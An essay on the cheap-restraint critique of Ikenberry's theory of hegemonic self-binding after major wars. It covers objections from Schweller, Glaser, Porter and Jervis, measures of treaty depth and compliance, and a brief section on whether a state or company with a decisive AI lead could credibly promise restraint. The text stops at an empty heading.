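# The Cheap-Restraint Critique of Hegemonic Self-Binding

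## What self-binding means and why critics call it cheap

In international relations, a hegemon is a state much stronger than the others and able to shape the rules they live under. Self-binding means accepting rules or institutions that limit one's own later use of power, in order to reassure others. The best-known case is the United States after the Second World War. In the late 1940s it produced about 45 percent of the world's output, led in military power, technology and finance, and helped found a group of international bodies whose rules applied to itself as well as its partners. According to one account, this self-binding reassured weaker states and made American leadership acceptable to them. Proponents of the cheap-restraint critique question how much American rule-keeping can prove, because the rules mostly suited the United States.

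The account is chiefly the work of the American political scientist G. John Ikenberry. In *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order* (1998), he asked why the Western alliances had outlived the Soviet threat. In *After Victory* (2001), he broadened his answer into a theory of how the winners of great wars use their resulting power.

### The bargain after a war

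Ikenberry starts from the ends of major wars in 1648, 1713, 1815, 1919 and 1945. Each war wrecked the old rules and greatly changed the distribution of power. The winner gained what Ikenberry calls a "windfall" of power, a surplus it had not held a few years earlier and might not hold for long.

A state in that position has three broad choices. It can dominate, using its strength to win every dispute over who gets what. It can withdraw. Or it can try to turn its temporary advantage into a lasting order that other states support willingly. Ikenberry thinks leading states have usually had reason to prefer the third course. But the weaker states know that the first two remain open, and they have no particular reason to believe a winner's promise not to take them.

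Both fears were real in the 1940s, and in Europe the fear of abandonment was often stronger. *American power and the empire of capitalist democracy* (Ikenberry, 2001) cites a recollection of how Ernest Bevin, the British foreign minister, reacted to George Marshall's June 1947 speech promising American aid. Bevin noticed the offer of money, but his first thought was that the Americans would not retreat into their own hemisphere as they had after the First World War.

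These fears matter to the leader too. Frightened states look for protection, classically by combining against the strongest state. Kenneth Waltz, a leading theorist of the balance of power, held that weaker states will always tend to do this. A leader can suppress such a coalition by force, but it has to keep doing so indefinitely, which costs more than cooperation that others give freely.

The leader offers to join institutions that limit how and when it can use its power, and in exchange the weaker states commit themselves to an order whose main features the leader has chosen. Ikenberry calls this commitment "lock in". The leader gives up some short-term gains it could have extracted by pressing its advantage, and gets an arrangement that should still favor it after its relative strength has declined. In *Getting Hegemony Right*, an essay for general readers, Ikenberry turns this into practical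 advice for Washington, arguing that Russia and Japan would not stay weak forever and that how America treated them in their weak years would affect how they treated America later.

Ikenberry admits that it is less obvious why weaker states would tie themselves more closely to a much stronger one. If they expect the leader's power to decline, they might do better to wait and bargain later. He answers that they face the greatest danger at the start, when the gap is widest. A limit on the leader's power is worth most to them then, and the leader also has the most to offer.

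Ikenberry quotes 1965 Senate testimony in which Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state, described the exchange from the leader's side. The United States had more than 4,300 treaties and international agreements, two-thirds of them from the previous 25 years, and each one limited its freedom of action in some way. Rusk thought the country gained more than it lost, because the agreements let it predict what others would do.

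### What "returns to power" means

The theory's central term is "returns to power", meaning how much a party can gain from being ahead at a given moment. In domestic politics, for example, returns to power are low in a working democracy, because the party that wins an election gets to govern but cannot outlaw the losers or cancel the next vote. The losers can accept the result because their losses are limited and they may win power back. Returns are very high in a country where the winner of a power struggle takes everything and can prevent any future challenge, so nobody there can accept losing.

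Ikenberry applies this to relations between states. An order is "constitutional" to the extent that its institutions limit the returns to power, so that a state that suddenly gains a lead cannot turn it into permanent domination. An order that rests only on a balance of power, or only on coercion by the strongest state, is not constitutional at all. Most real orders fall somewhere in between, and he treats the constitutional order as an ideal type that no postwar settlement has fully matched. Roland (2003), a historian reviewing the book, quotes the sentence that sums up the theory: stable political orders have "low returns to power and high returns to institutions."

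### Two conditions

Ikenberry names two factors that determine how far a leading state can bind itself. One is the size of the power gap between it and weaker states. A bigger gap gives the leader more to trade, since it can forgo gains now, and makes the weaker states more eager to put its power under some sort of rules.

The other is the type of government. Ikenberry argues that democracies can make commitments that stick because their policy passes through a legislature, courts, a press and rival parties, which makes sudden reversals harder and lets outsiders see them coming. Foreigners can also take part in the process through what he calls "voice opportunities". One example is the lobbying for Japanese interests in Washington, which the political analyst Pat Choate attacked in a 1990 bestseller. Ikenberry sees this access as a strength of the American system, because a country that can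 argue its case inside the hegemon's capital has less reason to organize against it.

Ikenberry tests the two conditions on three settlements. In 1815 Britain led and tried to use institutions to restrain power, but its partners were mostly monarchies. A proposed general guarantee of security failed because those governments could not bind themselves; Tsar Alexander of Russia's foreign policy, for example, was highly personal and changeable. In 1919 the main Western powers were democracies and a bargain was within reach. Ikenberry attributes its failure to more accidental causes, including Woodrow Wilson's stubbornness and Washington's poor use of its power. By 1945 both conditions held. The American lead was far greater than in 1919, and the important partners were democracies or were becoming so under occupation.

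### The institutions of 1944 to 1951

The United States then built institutions on a scale that no earlier great power had attempted. Between 1944 and 1951 it led the creation of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank (the Bretton Woods institutions), the United Nations, the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), and alliances in Asia, including the security treaty with Japan. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) also dates from these years.

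In Ikenberry's account, institutions can bind states without a world police force by specifying what each state should do and making it difficult and disadvantageous to do otherwise. An army that plans and trains with its allies and serves under a joint command cannot easily act against them, and its government would lose a great deal by pulling it out. Deudney and Ikenberry (1999), in *The nature and sources of liberal international order*, use the term "co-binding" for the mutual version, in which states constrain one another through shared arrangements. Their chief example is NATO, whose first secretary general, Lord Ismay, is supposed to have said that it existed to keep the Russians out, the Americans in and the Germans down. On this view, the alliance let West Germany rearm against the Soviet Union without alarming France, because German forces would be part of a larger structure that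 included the Americans.

In Ikenberry's account, the United States pursued its own interests. It wanted open markets and access to raw materials in Europe and Asia, and it put financial pressure on Britain and others to give up their preferential trading blocs. But the Europeans feared another depression and wanted a more regulated system, and Washington moved far from its first free-trade proposals because it preferred an agreement to a deadlock. Ikenberry also grants that the United States tried to lock in other states while leaving itself "as unencumbered as possible". He argues that the institutions still set some limits on American power, though he repeatedly qualifies this claim with phrases such as "at least to some extent".

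The Cold War makes the claim hard to check, as Ikenberry says. Allies with a common enemy cooperate anyway, so forty years of harmony in the West could be due as much to the Soviet threat as to binding rules. He therefore gives much weight to the years after 1989. Waltz and other balance-of-power theorists expected NATO to weaken and the allies to drift away from the United States once no rival checked it. A decade later, NATO had taken in new members, the American and Japanese governments had reaffirmed their alliance, and there was no sign of a coalition against the United States. Ikenberry took this as evidence that the institutions had an effect of their own.

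### The critique

Critics of the self-binding account argue that the postwar United States' long record of compliance is what one would expect whether or not the rules restrained it. The United States had the largest hand in writing the rules, they mostly asked for things it wanted anyway, and where one might have hurt it, it usually kept a way out, such as its veto in the UN Security Council. Its position resembles that of a landlord in a town full of empty flats who promises not to raise the rent and keeps her word for ten years, when any increase would have driven her tenants away. If a new railway then doubled what the flats could fetch, those ten years would tell the tenants very little about what she would do next. Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praised Ikenberry's book but doubted that "binding institutions" effectively limit a hegemon's power.

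Cheap restraint is keeping a limit that rules out nothing the leading state wants at that moment. Costly restraint is keeping a limit when the state would gain more by breaking it, leaving aside how others would respond, such as by retaliating or withdrawing their cooperation. The definition leaves out these responses because a state may keep an irksome rule precisely for fear of losing its allies. Ikenberry describes this mechanism, and it ought to count as costly restraint.

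Neither term implies anything about motive. The landlord may have been sincere, and her promise may have been useful to tenants who wanted to plan ahead. The label can also change, since the same promise was cheap before the railway and costly after it. A critic can therefore accept nearly everything Ikenberry reports about the 1940s, including the treaties and consultations, and reject only the inference from that record to how a hegemon behaves when tempted. The disagreement is about how often a rule blocked something Washington badly wanted, and what Washington did in those cases.

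The dispute continues. Ikenberry (2019), in *Reflections on After Victory*, revisited the argument in light of the Iraq War and what he called the Trump administration's "radical assault" on the postwar order. *The Rules-Based International Order*, an analysis by the historian Trachtenberg (2025), opens with European alarm that the United States was turning against its allies.

### Why the question matters for AI

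Advanced artificial intelligence may produce another windfall. Many governments believe that mastering AI will bring them "tremendous strategic advantages", according to *AI and Grand Strategy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. The "restraint" that the paper recommends is a grand strategy based on a modest view of what American security requires, which is different from self-binding. A state that got far enough ahead would face the choice Ikenberry describes, and the states behind it would have the same reasons to worry.

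*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) addresses this problem. Some people claim that powerful AI would let the United States shift the balance of power dramatically in its favor. Patell and Guest allow that this may be technically impossible, but the danger would remain because adversaries act on what they perceive. If they come to see American AI development as a severe enough threat, they may be more likely to take extreme preventive action before it is complete. The United States might lower that risk if it could convincingly show other countries that its most capable AI systems would not threaten their survival.

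People need some reason to believe a promise not to exploit a decisive lead in AI. The obvious precedent is the postwar United States, which had an enormous lead, accepted limits on it and, on Ikenberry's reading, largely kept to them. If the critics are right that the United States gave up little by doing so, the precedent is much weaker, because a promise about AI would matter most when the leader had the most to gain from breaking it.

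The same question applies to a company that pulls well ahead of its competitors and promises them, its government or the public that it will not abuse its position, though the precedent fits less well. Such a company may meet Ikenberry's first condition, a wide gap in power, but it has no electorate or legislature to make its promises visible and slow to reverse. Ikenberry's leading state also has a selfish reason to accept limits, because it expects its advantage to fade and wants favorable rules in place when that happens. An AI developer or government that expected its lead to keep growing would have much less need for such rules.

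## Why rules may fail to hold the state that wrote them

A leading state can have good reasons to accept a rule and later have better reasons to break it. Ikenberry mostly explains the acceptance. His critics care more about what follows, when a rule stands between the leader and something it badly wants. No single critic lays out the whole case, but the published objections fit together as four premises:

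1. A leading state has the largest say in writing the rules, so most of them require little that it would not do anyway.
2. When a rule does require more, the leader keeps it only while the penalties for breaking it, such as lost cooperation, outweigh the gain.
3. Weaker states can impose only limited penalties, so if the stakes are high enough the gain will be larger.
4. High-stakes cases are the ones in which weaker states most need the rule to hold.

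The strong version of the critique is that rules never bind a hegemon. The weak version is that others can infer very little from a hegemon's good record so far about how it will act in a hard case. The weak version follows if most of that record consists of easy cases. The strong version does not follow from the premises, because the second premise allows for rules that hold under moderate temptation.

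### Schweller's dilemma

Randall Schweller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, came closest to the strong version in his 2001 review of *After Victory*. Henry Nau of George Washington University quotes the review's central claim in *Institutionalized Disagreement*, a 2002 exchange of letters among Jervis, Nau and Schweller: "Institutions cannot be both autonomous and capable of binding strong states." An institution that serves the strong state can bind weak ones because it has that state's power behind it, but an institution independent of the strong state lacks that power and so has no means of binding its strongest member.

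Suppose a trade tribunal rules against a small exporter. The exporter complies because the largest economy wants the ruling respected and could close its market to the exporter's goods. If the tribunal then rules against the largest economy, no other state can put the same pressure on it to comply.

NATO's military arrangements lend the dilemma some support. Trachtenberg points out that the United States set up its own command in Europe, EUCOM, so that it could act alone if necessary, which the integrated NATO command by itself would not have allowed. Although American officials consulted Britain and France during the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1962 about what to do if the other side cut off access to the city, and the three governments created a planning body outside NATO for the purpose, the United States was ready to act without them.

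The dilemma, though, assumes that only a stronger party can bind a state. Ikenberry's institutions are supposed to bind a state by making it lose a lot if it leaves, and the United States could lose a lot by leaving an alliance even if that alliance depended entirely on American money and troops.

Charles Glaser, also of George Washington University, attacks the theory at length in a 2019 article but concedes that an established order is "at least partly a constraint". Trade organizations and alliances take time, wealth and political capital to build. A state can break with one quickly but cannot quickly replace it, although a sufficiently powerful state may be able to revise the order in the longer run. The useful question is then how much a state would lose by leaving compared with the temptation to leave, and calling the rules either a "tool" or "powerless" does not answer it.

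### When the stakes are high enough

Glaser's own objection is narrower than the dilemma and harder to answer. He argues that a powerful state cannot effectively limit its ability to use its power when the stakes are high, as in a major war, military coercion or a crippling trade war. He accepts that breaking an agreement damages the state's reputation, so others cooperate with it less, and that the weakened norm may free other states to do things it dislikes. But in such cases these losses may be small compared with the benefits. They also come later than the benefits, and governments usually give the future less weight than the present.

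A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose cooperation with weaker states is worth 10 units a year to the leader, and it would lose all of that for good by breaking a rule. Suppose also that it values each coming year at nine-tenths of the year before. The lost cooperation is then worth 90 units today. The leader will keep the rule if breaking it would bring in 60 units, and break it if the prize is 150. In general it keeps the rule when

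T ≤ δV / (1 − δ),

where T is the one-time gain from breaking, V the yearly value of cooperation, and δ the weight on next year relative to this one. With a less patient government, at δ = 0.7, the lost cooperation is worth only about 23 units, and the leader breaks the rule for 60. The threshold also falls if V falls, that is, if the leader comes to need the others less.

Below the threshold, the rule affects what the leader does. A leader that passes up 60 units for fear of losing 90 is practicing costly restraint, since it would have taken the 60 without the penalty. Above the threshold, the rule has no effect, and Glaser thinks self-enforcing agreements become difficult or virtually impossible to design once the benefits of defection are large.

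Alliances are his prime example of why this matters. If the powerful ally expects to lose too much in a great war, it can stay out and abandon its partner. It can also coerce or attack the partner, which may have weakened itself by joining, for instance by letting foreign troops onto its soil. Institutional binding will do little to reduce either danger, and those are the dangers a weak state worries about.

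Weak states join such alliances anyway, and Ikenberry treats their willingness as a sign that binding reassures them. Glaser has other explanations. Protection against a present enemy may matter more to them than added exposure to a friend, or every alternative may be worse. The weaker state may also believe that the leader has little interest in exploiting it. He thinks this last belief explains why Western Europeans were not very worried about allying with the United States, a country far stronger than West Germany. They judged its intentions by its democratic government and its long reluctance to get involved in European security.

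Schweller's historical examples are less convincing than the logic. Glaser lists three: the Eisenhower administration refused to support Britain and France in the Suez crisis, the Kennedy administration adopted the military strategy of flexible response over allied opposition, and the Nixon administration moved to normalize relations with China without consulting Japan. Schweller complains that these acts violated "the spirit of multilateral cooperation", a lesser charge than breaking a rule. Glaser notes one possible objection, that the examples do not reach the core of the theory, which concerns weaker states' wish to protect themselves from the dominant power. In all three cases Washington disappointed allies but did not turn its power on them.

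Glaser prefers a case in which effective binding would have solved a problem, but the governments concerned did not trust it to work. After the Second World War, some American officials, including the diplomat George Kennan, favored a purely European body to contain West Germany. The British and French opposed this because they feared that Germany, once it had recovered and rearmed, would be too strong for any such body to hold. They wanted the United States in Europe as well. Glaser concludes that institutional binding would not have worked, but that American power could.

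This is good evidence of what two worried governments believed in the 1940s, but weaker evidence against Ikenberry, because the remedy they chose was itself an institution, NATO, intended partly to keep the Americans in Europe.

### Porter on exemptions

Patrick Porter, who teaches international security at the University of Birmingham, relies more on history than on theory. In a 2018 paper for the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, he writes that the United States "did not bind itself with the rules of the system" but stretched or broke liberal rules to shape a supposedly liberal order. Porter thinks any leading power would face the same pressure, because some states refuse to defer to the rules, and a power that means to enforce an order on them will claim privileges it denies to others. He cites Michael Ignatieff, once an advocate of American empire, who wrote that the imperial role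 means laying down the rules America wants while exempting itself from others, such as the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and the International Criminal Court.

From 2003 on, Ikenberry himself complained that the George W. Bush administration offered the world a system in which America rules without abiding by rules, which he called "in effect, empire". Porter (2020) agrees in *Wrestling with Fog*, and adds that the description has fit American hegemony since it began in 1945.

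Porter's charge conflates breaking an accepted rule with declining to accept one. Kyoto and the court are examples of the second, since the United States never joined either. Staying out of an agreement shows that a hegemon can choose which rules to accept, but not that agreements fail to hold the states that join them. A state that avoids the rules most likely to hurt it will have a clean record with the rest. Porter's exemptions therefore support the weak version of the critique better than the strong one.

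Reviewers of Porter's 2020 book raised other objections in *Roundtable 13-7* (Craig, Drieschova and colleagues, 2021). William Wohlforth, who shares much of Porter's realism, pointed out that hypocrisy pervades all international politics, and that "you cannot do a net assessment by only looking at costs." Alena Drieschova argued that Porter was looking at the wrong evidence, and that to judge whether norms matter, one should look mainly at how other states respond when the United States breaks them. Porter accepted that institutions matter but insisted that great powers always use them in their own interests.

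### Self-interest does not settle it

That last claim, that the rules served the leader's interests, is probably the most common objection to Ikenberry. It does not refute him on its own, because an agreement signed out of self-interest can still constrain whoever signed it. A household takes out a mortgage because it is better off with the house and the debt than with neither. If the boiler fails two years later, in the same month that one of the earners loses a job, the household would much rather keep that month's payment. It pays anyway because it would otherwise lose the house.

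Ikenberry's leading state accepts limits on its power because it expects to come out ahead overall, so showing that American-made rules were good for America overall does not count against his theory. A critic has to show that the rules suited America every time they applied. That is a claim about the depth of cooperation, meaning how far an agreement moves a state from what it would have done without it, and a critic cannot establish it just by noting who benefited.

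The mortgage comparison also helps the critics. A bank can go to court to have the house seized, but weaker states have no comparable way to enforce rules against a hegemon. They can withdraw cooperation, and how much that hurts depends on how much the hegemon still wants it. So the comparison answers the objection from self-interest but leaves Glaser's threshold in place.

### How the two versions fare

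The strong version has trouble explaining three cases Trachtenberg describes in which much weaker allies got their way. In late 1950 the United States pressed for rapid West German rearmament and threatened to withhold combat troops from Europe if the allies did not agree. They resisted, especially the Germans, and Washington changed course. In 1954 France refused to ratify the European Defense Community, a proposed joint European army that the Eisenhower administration strongly wanted. The multilateral force, another American-sponsored plan, collapsed in the early 1960s.

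Trachtenberg does not credit NATO for any of this. He thinks the allies mattered because the United States could not build a counterweight to the Soviet Union without them, and that the alliance as an institution did little to limit American freedom of action. A defender of the strong version could accept all three cases if they are read this way.

But Trachtenberg also finds that NATO made the American commitment to Europe firmer than a unilateral promise would have been, even one backed by troops in Germany. This gave countries like France more freedom to oppose Washington, since they had less reason to fear that it would abandon them. That looks like a limit on American power, though he does not present it as one. The threat to leave was one of Washington's main sources of influence over its allies, and an institution that makes leaving harder weakens that threat. Washington could still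 use it, however. Glaser notes that it sometimes threatened to abandon the alliance or cut its forces to keep its allies from acquiring nuclear weapons, and Trachtenberg believes that when Europeans deferred against their own judgment, they did so from fear of what the United States might do. So the claim that rules never bind a hegemon is too strong, though the binding here was partial and indirect.

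The weak version is easier to defend. Suppose an outside government thinks a leader is equally likely to be restrained or aggressive. Either kind of leader would keep a rule that requires no sacrifice, so ten years of keeping it should not change the outside government's estimate. Now suppose a hard case arises, in which a restrained leader would keep the rule eight times out of ten and an aggressive one only twice. If the leader keeps it, the outside government should raise its estimate that the leader is restrained from 50 percent to 80 percent.

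The weak version depends on hard cases being rare in the record, which critics have more often assumed than counted. The calculation also treats the leader's character as fixed and compliance only as something outsiders learn from. If years of keeping easy rules change what the leader wants or is able to do, they could improve how it behaves in hard cases, even if outsiders learn little from its record. Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, made roughly this argument in the 2002 letters.

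### Jervis's reply

Jervis accepts Schweller's argument that institutions are too weak to restrain major powers whose leaders have decided that their interests call for breaking the rules. But he objects that Schweller looks only at the moment of decision, by which time institutions may already have shaped the state's options and preferences. Jervis names four ways this can happen.

The first is habit. Officials become used to handling problems through certain channels and keep using them, though Jervis does not think habit counts for much when vital interests are involved. The second is constituencies. An institution gains supporters in government departments, interest groups and the public, who supply information, arguments and sometimes political pressure. He says they too are unlikely to prevail on an issue that leaders see as crucial and have strong views about.

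The third is capabilities, where the argument is most concrete. Leaders can use only the tools they have, and institutions may have influenced which tools were built years earlier. Jervis takes an example from Jeffrey Legro's research on chemical weapons. The British, German and American militaries disliked these weapons and neglected them between the wars. In the Second World War the weapons were therefore much less attractive than they would have been after a decade of investment, and nobody had to overrule a leader who was eager to use gas. Jervis acknowledges that this example comes from inside states, where one expects institutions to be stronger than they are between states.

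Jervis's international example is Germany's lack of nuclear weapons, much of which he attributes to NATO and its Nuclear Planning Group having met West German needs for security and status. The evidence of American threats weakens that example, since coercion by the hegemon may explain much of the outcome. The example also concerns a secondary state. For the hegemon, Jervis suggests that the United States could extend security guarantees to Eastern and Central Europe because NATO already existed, and he doubts that it would have done so alone. In that case, the institution extended the leading state's reach rather than restraining it.

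The fourth way, perhaps the most important in Jervis's view, is socialization, the slow change in what people and states want and think feasible. His most striking example is from December 1981, when the Politburo discussed Poland. The party ideologue Mikhail Suslov argued against armed intervention, saying that the Soviet Union had done a great deal of work for peace and could not now change its position. One speech cannot establish what decided the matter, but in it a leader of a great power treated earlier public commitments as a reason to hold back. Jervis is more doubtful about the United States. Its power and insularity let it resist much of this influence, which he says helps explain why "Schweller is more convincing than Ikenberry".

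He adds that these effects can build on one another, because each state acts on what it expects the others to do. An institution that could not stop a war once a crisis had begun might still prevent the war by keeping relations from reaching a crisis. The GATT lowered tariffs, which expanded trade and, with it, domestic support for more trade. Its weak procedures for settling disputes got governments used to a mild form of adjudication, which prepared the way for the stronger World Trade Organization.

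Jervis admits that an argument this broad risks confusing the influence of institutions with that of history in general, and that socialization is hard to trace.

### Nau's reply and Schweller's answer to it

Nau criticizes both Ikenberry and Schweller. He says that in Ikenberry's own analysis, the size of the power gap and the presence of democracies decide whether a binding order appears, so institutions cannot be the primary cause. Schweller argued that the other democracies did not combine against the United States after the Soviet collapse because they trusted it, owing to "the benign nature of American intentions". Yet Schweller also holds, as realists generally do, that great powers tend to expand when they can. If the United States could expand and its allies did not fear it, something other than the realist account of state interests must explain this.

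Nau argues that differences in power frighten states less when they share an identity, by which he means the standards a state uses to judge when force is legitimate. This would explain why the Soviet Union's heavily institutionalized empire never became a constitutional order, while the leading democracies get along with relatively light institutions. His argument complicates the cheap-restraint critique. If allies trust the hegemon because of its identity, its rule-keeping may well prove little, as the critics say, but its good behavior can't be explained entirely by convenience either.

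Schweller disputes the premise that the United States was holding back. It had rushed to enlarge NATO and had sent troops to Haiti, Somalia, the Persian Gulf and two Balkan wars. It had forces in Afghanistan and might soon fight again in Iraq. He asks whether this is the record of a "bound hegemon". Jervis cites NATO's enlargement as an example of institutional influence, while Schweller treats it as unchecked expansion.

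Schweller is dismissive of identity. He says liberal democracy is compatible with both isolation, which was American policy before the Second World War, and activism, which has been American policy since. It has also coexisted with protectionism before 1934 and free trade after 1945. Hitler was a popular leader for years, and Schweller doubts that a Germany that kept re-electing him would have had interests any closer to America's. He thinks national interests come out of politics.

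Schweller says he has no idea how to determine a country's identity or how identity shapes foreign policy. These are fair questions, but they do not resolve the difficulty Nau raises. Schweller still needs to explain why a dominant state frightened its allies so little, and he offers no explanation that fits his theory.

### Schweller's test

His answer to Jervis is more productive. He points out that it was Ikenberry who introduced the idea of institutions that restrain concentrated power, so a reviewer had to ask whether they do. Jervis had once used a similar standard himself. In an essay on security regimes, Jervis wrote that handing money to a robber is not participation in a regime, however often it happens, because the act is too directly linked to immediate self-interest.

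Schweller then complains that the new argument is very hard to disprove. If a state breaks the rules, Jervis can always say that there would have been more breaches without the institution. To get around this, Schweller contrasts the argument with that of Robert Gilpin, a realist who held that a victorious hegemon creates institutions to serve its interests and that they weaken as rivals catch up. Schweller proposes tracking how often states depart from institutional rules and practices over a long period. If Jervis is right, departures should become rarer even while the hegemon declines. If they become more frequent as the hegemon clearly declines, the effects Jervis describes are either illusory or smaller than he claims.

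The hegemon's decline matters because, while it is dominant, both theories predict that states will mostly follow the rules. Jervis attributes this to learning and habit, and Gilpin to the hegemon's power. The two explanations predict different behavior only when that power fades. Decline also turns easy cases of restraint into hard ones, even if the rules stay the same, because rules written to suit the strongest economy in the world may hurt it once it has competitors. A hegemon that kept following its rules through that change would be good evidence against the weak version of the critique as well.

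The test would be difficult to run. Because the number of rules has grown enormously, a simple count of breaches would mislead, and a researcher would need to measure how often and how badly each rule was strained. Scholars disagree about when a hegemon is "clearly in decline", and Schweller allows that the interval may vary considerably. His wording also covers all member states, but the dispute with Ikenberry is about the strongest one, whose breaches would need a separate count. If the hegemon breaks more rules before it has declined, the result fits neither prediction neatly. Schweller published the proposal in the summer of 2002, some months before the invasion of Iraq, when much of the relevant evidence was not yet available.

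### Ikenberry's later replies

The Bush years forced Ikenberry to restate his claim, and in *Liberal Leviathan* (2011) he distinguishes two readings of his earlier book. On the bolder reading, the United States had tied itself into so many institutions and alliances that it could not get loose. On the more modest one, a president could try to pull the country out but would not want to, and would suffer for it if he did. Ikenberry writes that the Bush administration attempted what the bolder reading had called impossible, which was an "extraordinary puzzle" for him. He is cautious about the modest reading, writing that the administration "may well have paid a price" for its policies and certainly retreated from them in its last years.

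This is a considerable retreat. The prediction that a president would not want to break away had also failed, since one had tried. Only the claim about punishment is left, and it comes close to Glaser's picture of a state weighing a gain now against costs later. An administration that changes course after several bad years may have done so because allies withheld cooperation or because the policy was failing for other reasons, and the change alone does not show which. Punishment after the fact is also less than weaker states would want, because the invasion many of them opposed went ahead.

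Ikenberry attributed the trouble to deeper changes, including the rise of unipolarity, a world with a single great power. That fits the critics' second and third premises fairly well. A state without a rival needs allies less, so they can do less to punish it for breaking a rule. But he maintained that the crisis was one of American authority within the liberal order, and that most states still wanted open and loosely rule-based relations.

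In his 2019 look back at the book, Ikenberry also discussed the rise of China. He has not given up on binding. Trachtenberg finds the binding argument in all three of his major books on the subject, though the later ones describe order-building as a "rolling" process and put less weight on the single moment after the war. Porter noted in a 2018 paper that Ikenberry had come to fear a threat from inside the democracies, as working-class and middle-class voters lost faith in the order.

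This bears on one of the theory's two original conditions, democratic government, which was supposed to make reversals slow and visible. An election can bring in a government that campaigned on leaving, and foreigners then have warning of the reversal but little protection from it.

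## How to measure what a rule costs the state that follows it

Critics of the self-binding account assume that few of a hegemon's rules ever constrained it. To test this, a researcher has to know what each rule cost the state that followed it. The compliance rate, the share of its obligations that a state meets, does not measure this cost, because a state can score well by accepting only obligations it finds easy.

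### What a compliance rate leaves out

In *On compliance*, an influential defense of states as reliable treaty partners, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argued that states that fall short of a treaty have very often made no calculated decision to break it. The treaty's wording may be vague, the state may lack the means to comply, or circumstances may have changed since it signed. On this view, negotiation and technical help work better than punishment.

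The pair held that no empirical procedure can verify the overall level of compliance. They treated "states generally comply" and "states break treaties whenever doing so benefits them" as competing starting assumptions for research, and they gave reasons for thinking the first one plausible and useful. Other scholars often credit them with finding that compliance is generally good, which is a stronger claim than they made.

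Simmons (1998) pointed out in *Compliance with International Agreements*, a review of the field, that the right denominator for a compliance rate is far from clear. A state that has promised not to attack its neighbors keeps the promise every day, and a researcher could count that as one act of compliance or thousands. Rulings by courts and trade panels are easier to count, since each one orders a particular state to do a particular thing. But governments that submit to such rulings are likely to be the ones already willing to make concessions, so the resulting rate overstates compliance among states as a whole.

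Even an accurate compliance rate can be misleading. According to Chayes and Chayes, members of the International Whaling Convention fully complied with its commission's quotas, but the whale population crashed anyway because the quotas were too high.

### Depth of cooperation

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that states mostly comply with treaties but disputed what this shows about cooperation. States choose which treaties to join and help write them, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break. This selection effect distorts the evidence, since compliance can be excellent among states that have given up almost nothing.

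They illustrate this with a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the school orchestras. She counts mistakes at fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75 percent, and at fifteen in a rival district that has cut none. She hears equally few in both and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But she has not allowed for the difficulty of the music, and an orchestra with little time to practice can play Haydn instead of Mahler.

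A treaty's depth of cooperation is how far it moves a state from the course it would otherwise have taken. (Trade specialists also use "depth" in a different sense, for rules that reach past the border into domestic regulation.) Nobody can observe what a state would have done without a treaty, so Downs and his colleagues suggest two stand-ins, which they admit are crude: the state's behavior on the day it signed, and the trend in its behavior before then. The choice can matter a great deal. Suppose a country's tariff stands at 30 percent and has been falling by two points a year, and a treaty requires it to reach 20 percent in five years. The treaty's depth is ten points if measured from the day of signing, but zero if measured from the trend, because the tariff would have reached 20 percent anyway.

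A treaty can also be deeper for some members than for others. A rule that forces a small economy to rebuild its customs system may require only what the largest economy already does. Downs and his colleagues mostly discuss the depth of agreements as a whole, but the argument about self-binding depends on depth for the leader.

A simple model in the same article shows why deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. Without an agreement, two countries would each charge a 100 percent tariff. Under an agreement, either one gains in the short run by cheating while the other complies. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent holds only if each country expects two periods of retaliation for cheating. Even the threat of permanent retaliation can support a cut of only about 37 percent if the countries value each period at 95 percent of the one before. In the earlier inequality, T ≤ δV/(1 − δ), a deeper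 treaty raises both the temptation T and the yearly value of cooperation V, but T rises faster. Glaser's point about high stakes thus applies to ambitious rules generally, including those unrelated to war.

### Evidence from arms control, ozone and trade

If most treaties are shallow, their texts should look much like the plans governments already had. Downs and his colleagues found this in the nuclear agreements of the 1970s. The interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) froze the number of intercontinental missile launchers at a time when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those under construction. Both countries could still add submarine-launched missiles and improve what they had. SALT II required real cuts in launchers and bombers but allowed 40 percent more land-based missiles with several warheads. Including cruise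 missiles, each side's total number of nuclear weapons could grow by 50 to 70 percent. The arms control scholar Jozef Goldblat, whom they quote, saw "a remarkable compatibility" between the treaty's limits and the two sides' projected programs.

Later treaties fit the argument less well. The agreement on intermediate-range forces eliminated a class of missiles from Europe, and the START treaty cut strategic delivery vehicles by about 30 percent and warheads by 40 percent. Neither provided for enforcement. Downs and his colleagues reply that the Soviet system whose plans would serve as the baseline was disappearing. They add that nobody would measure NATO's depth by comparing Germany's behavior during the Second World War with its behavior afterward. This reply is fair for START, signed in 1991, but weaker for the intermediate-range agreement of 1987, when few people expected the Soviet Union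 to collapse.

The Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a standard example of successful cooperation, but most of the cuts in emissions came before countries ratified it. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler, whom the article cites, concluded that the treaty formalized reductions polluters were already prepared to make. Early cuts are hard to interpret, however, since governments and firms may reduce emissions because they expect a treaty.

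Trade agreements became deeper over time, and their enforcement became stronger. Under the GATT, either party to a dispute could veto a panel's report, and members used sanctions only once. The Uruguay Round of the early 1990s removed many more trade barriers and created the World Trade Organization. Under WTO rules, a panel's report takes effect unless every member rejects it, and the right to retaliate is automatic. Downs and his colleagues believe that governments would not have accepted the deeper commitments without the stronger penalties.

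Ranking these agreements by compliance would put some of them in the wrong order. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was the most ambitious arms agreement up to that time and, according to the article, since, but it also had the most compliance problems. Japan violated it systematically and often secretly, and two American aircraft carriers displaced about 36,000 tons each, above the limit of 33,000. The SALT interim agreement would rank far higher on compliance, although it required far less.

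### The correlation between depth and enforcement

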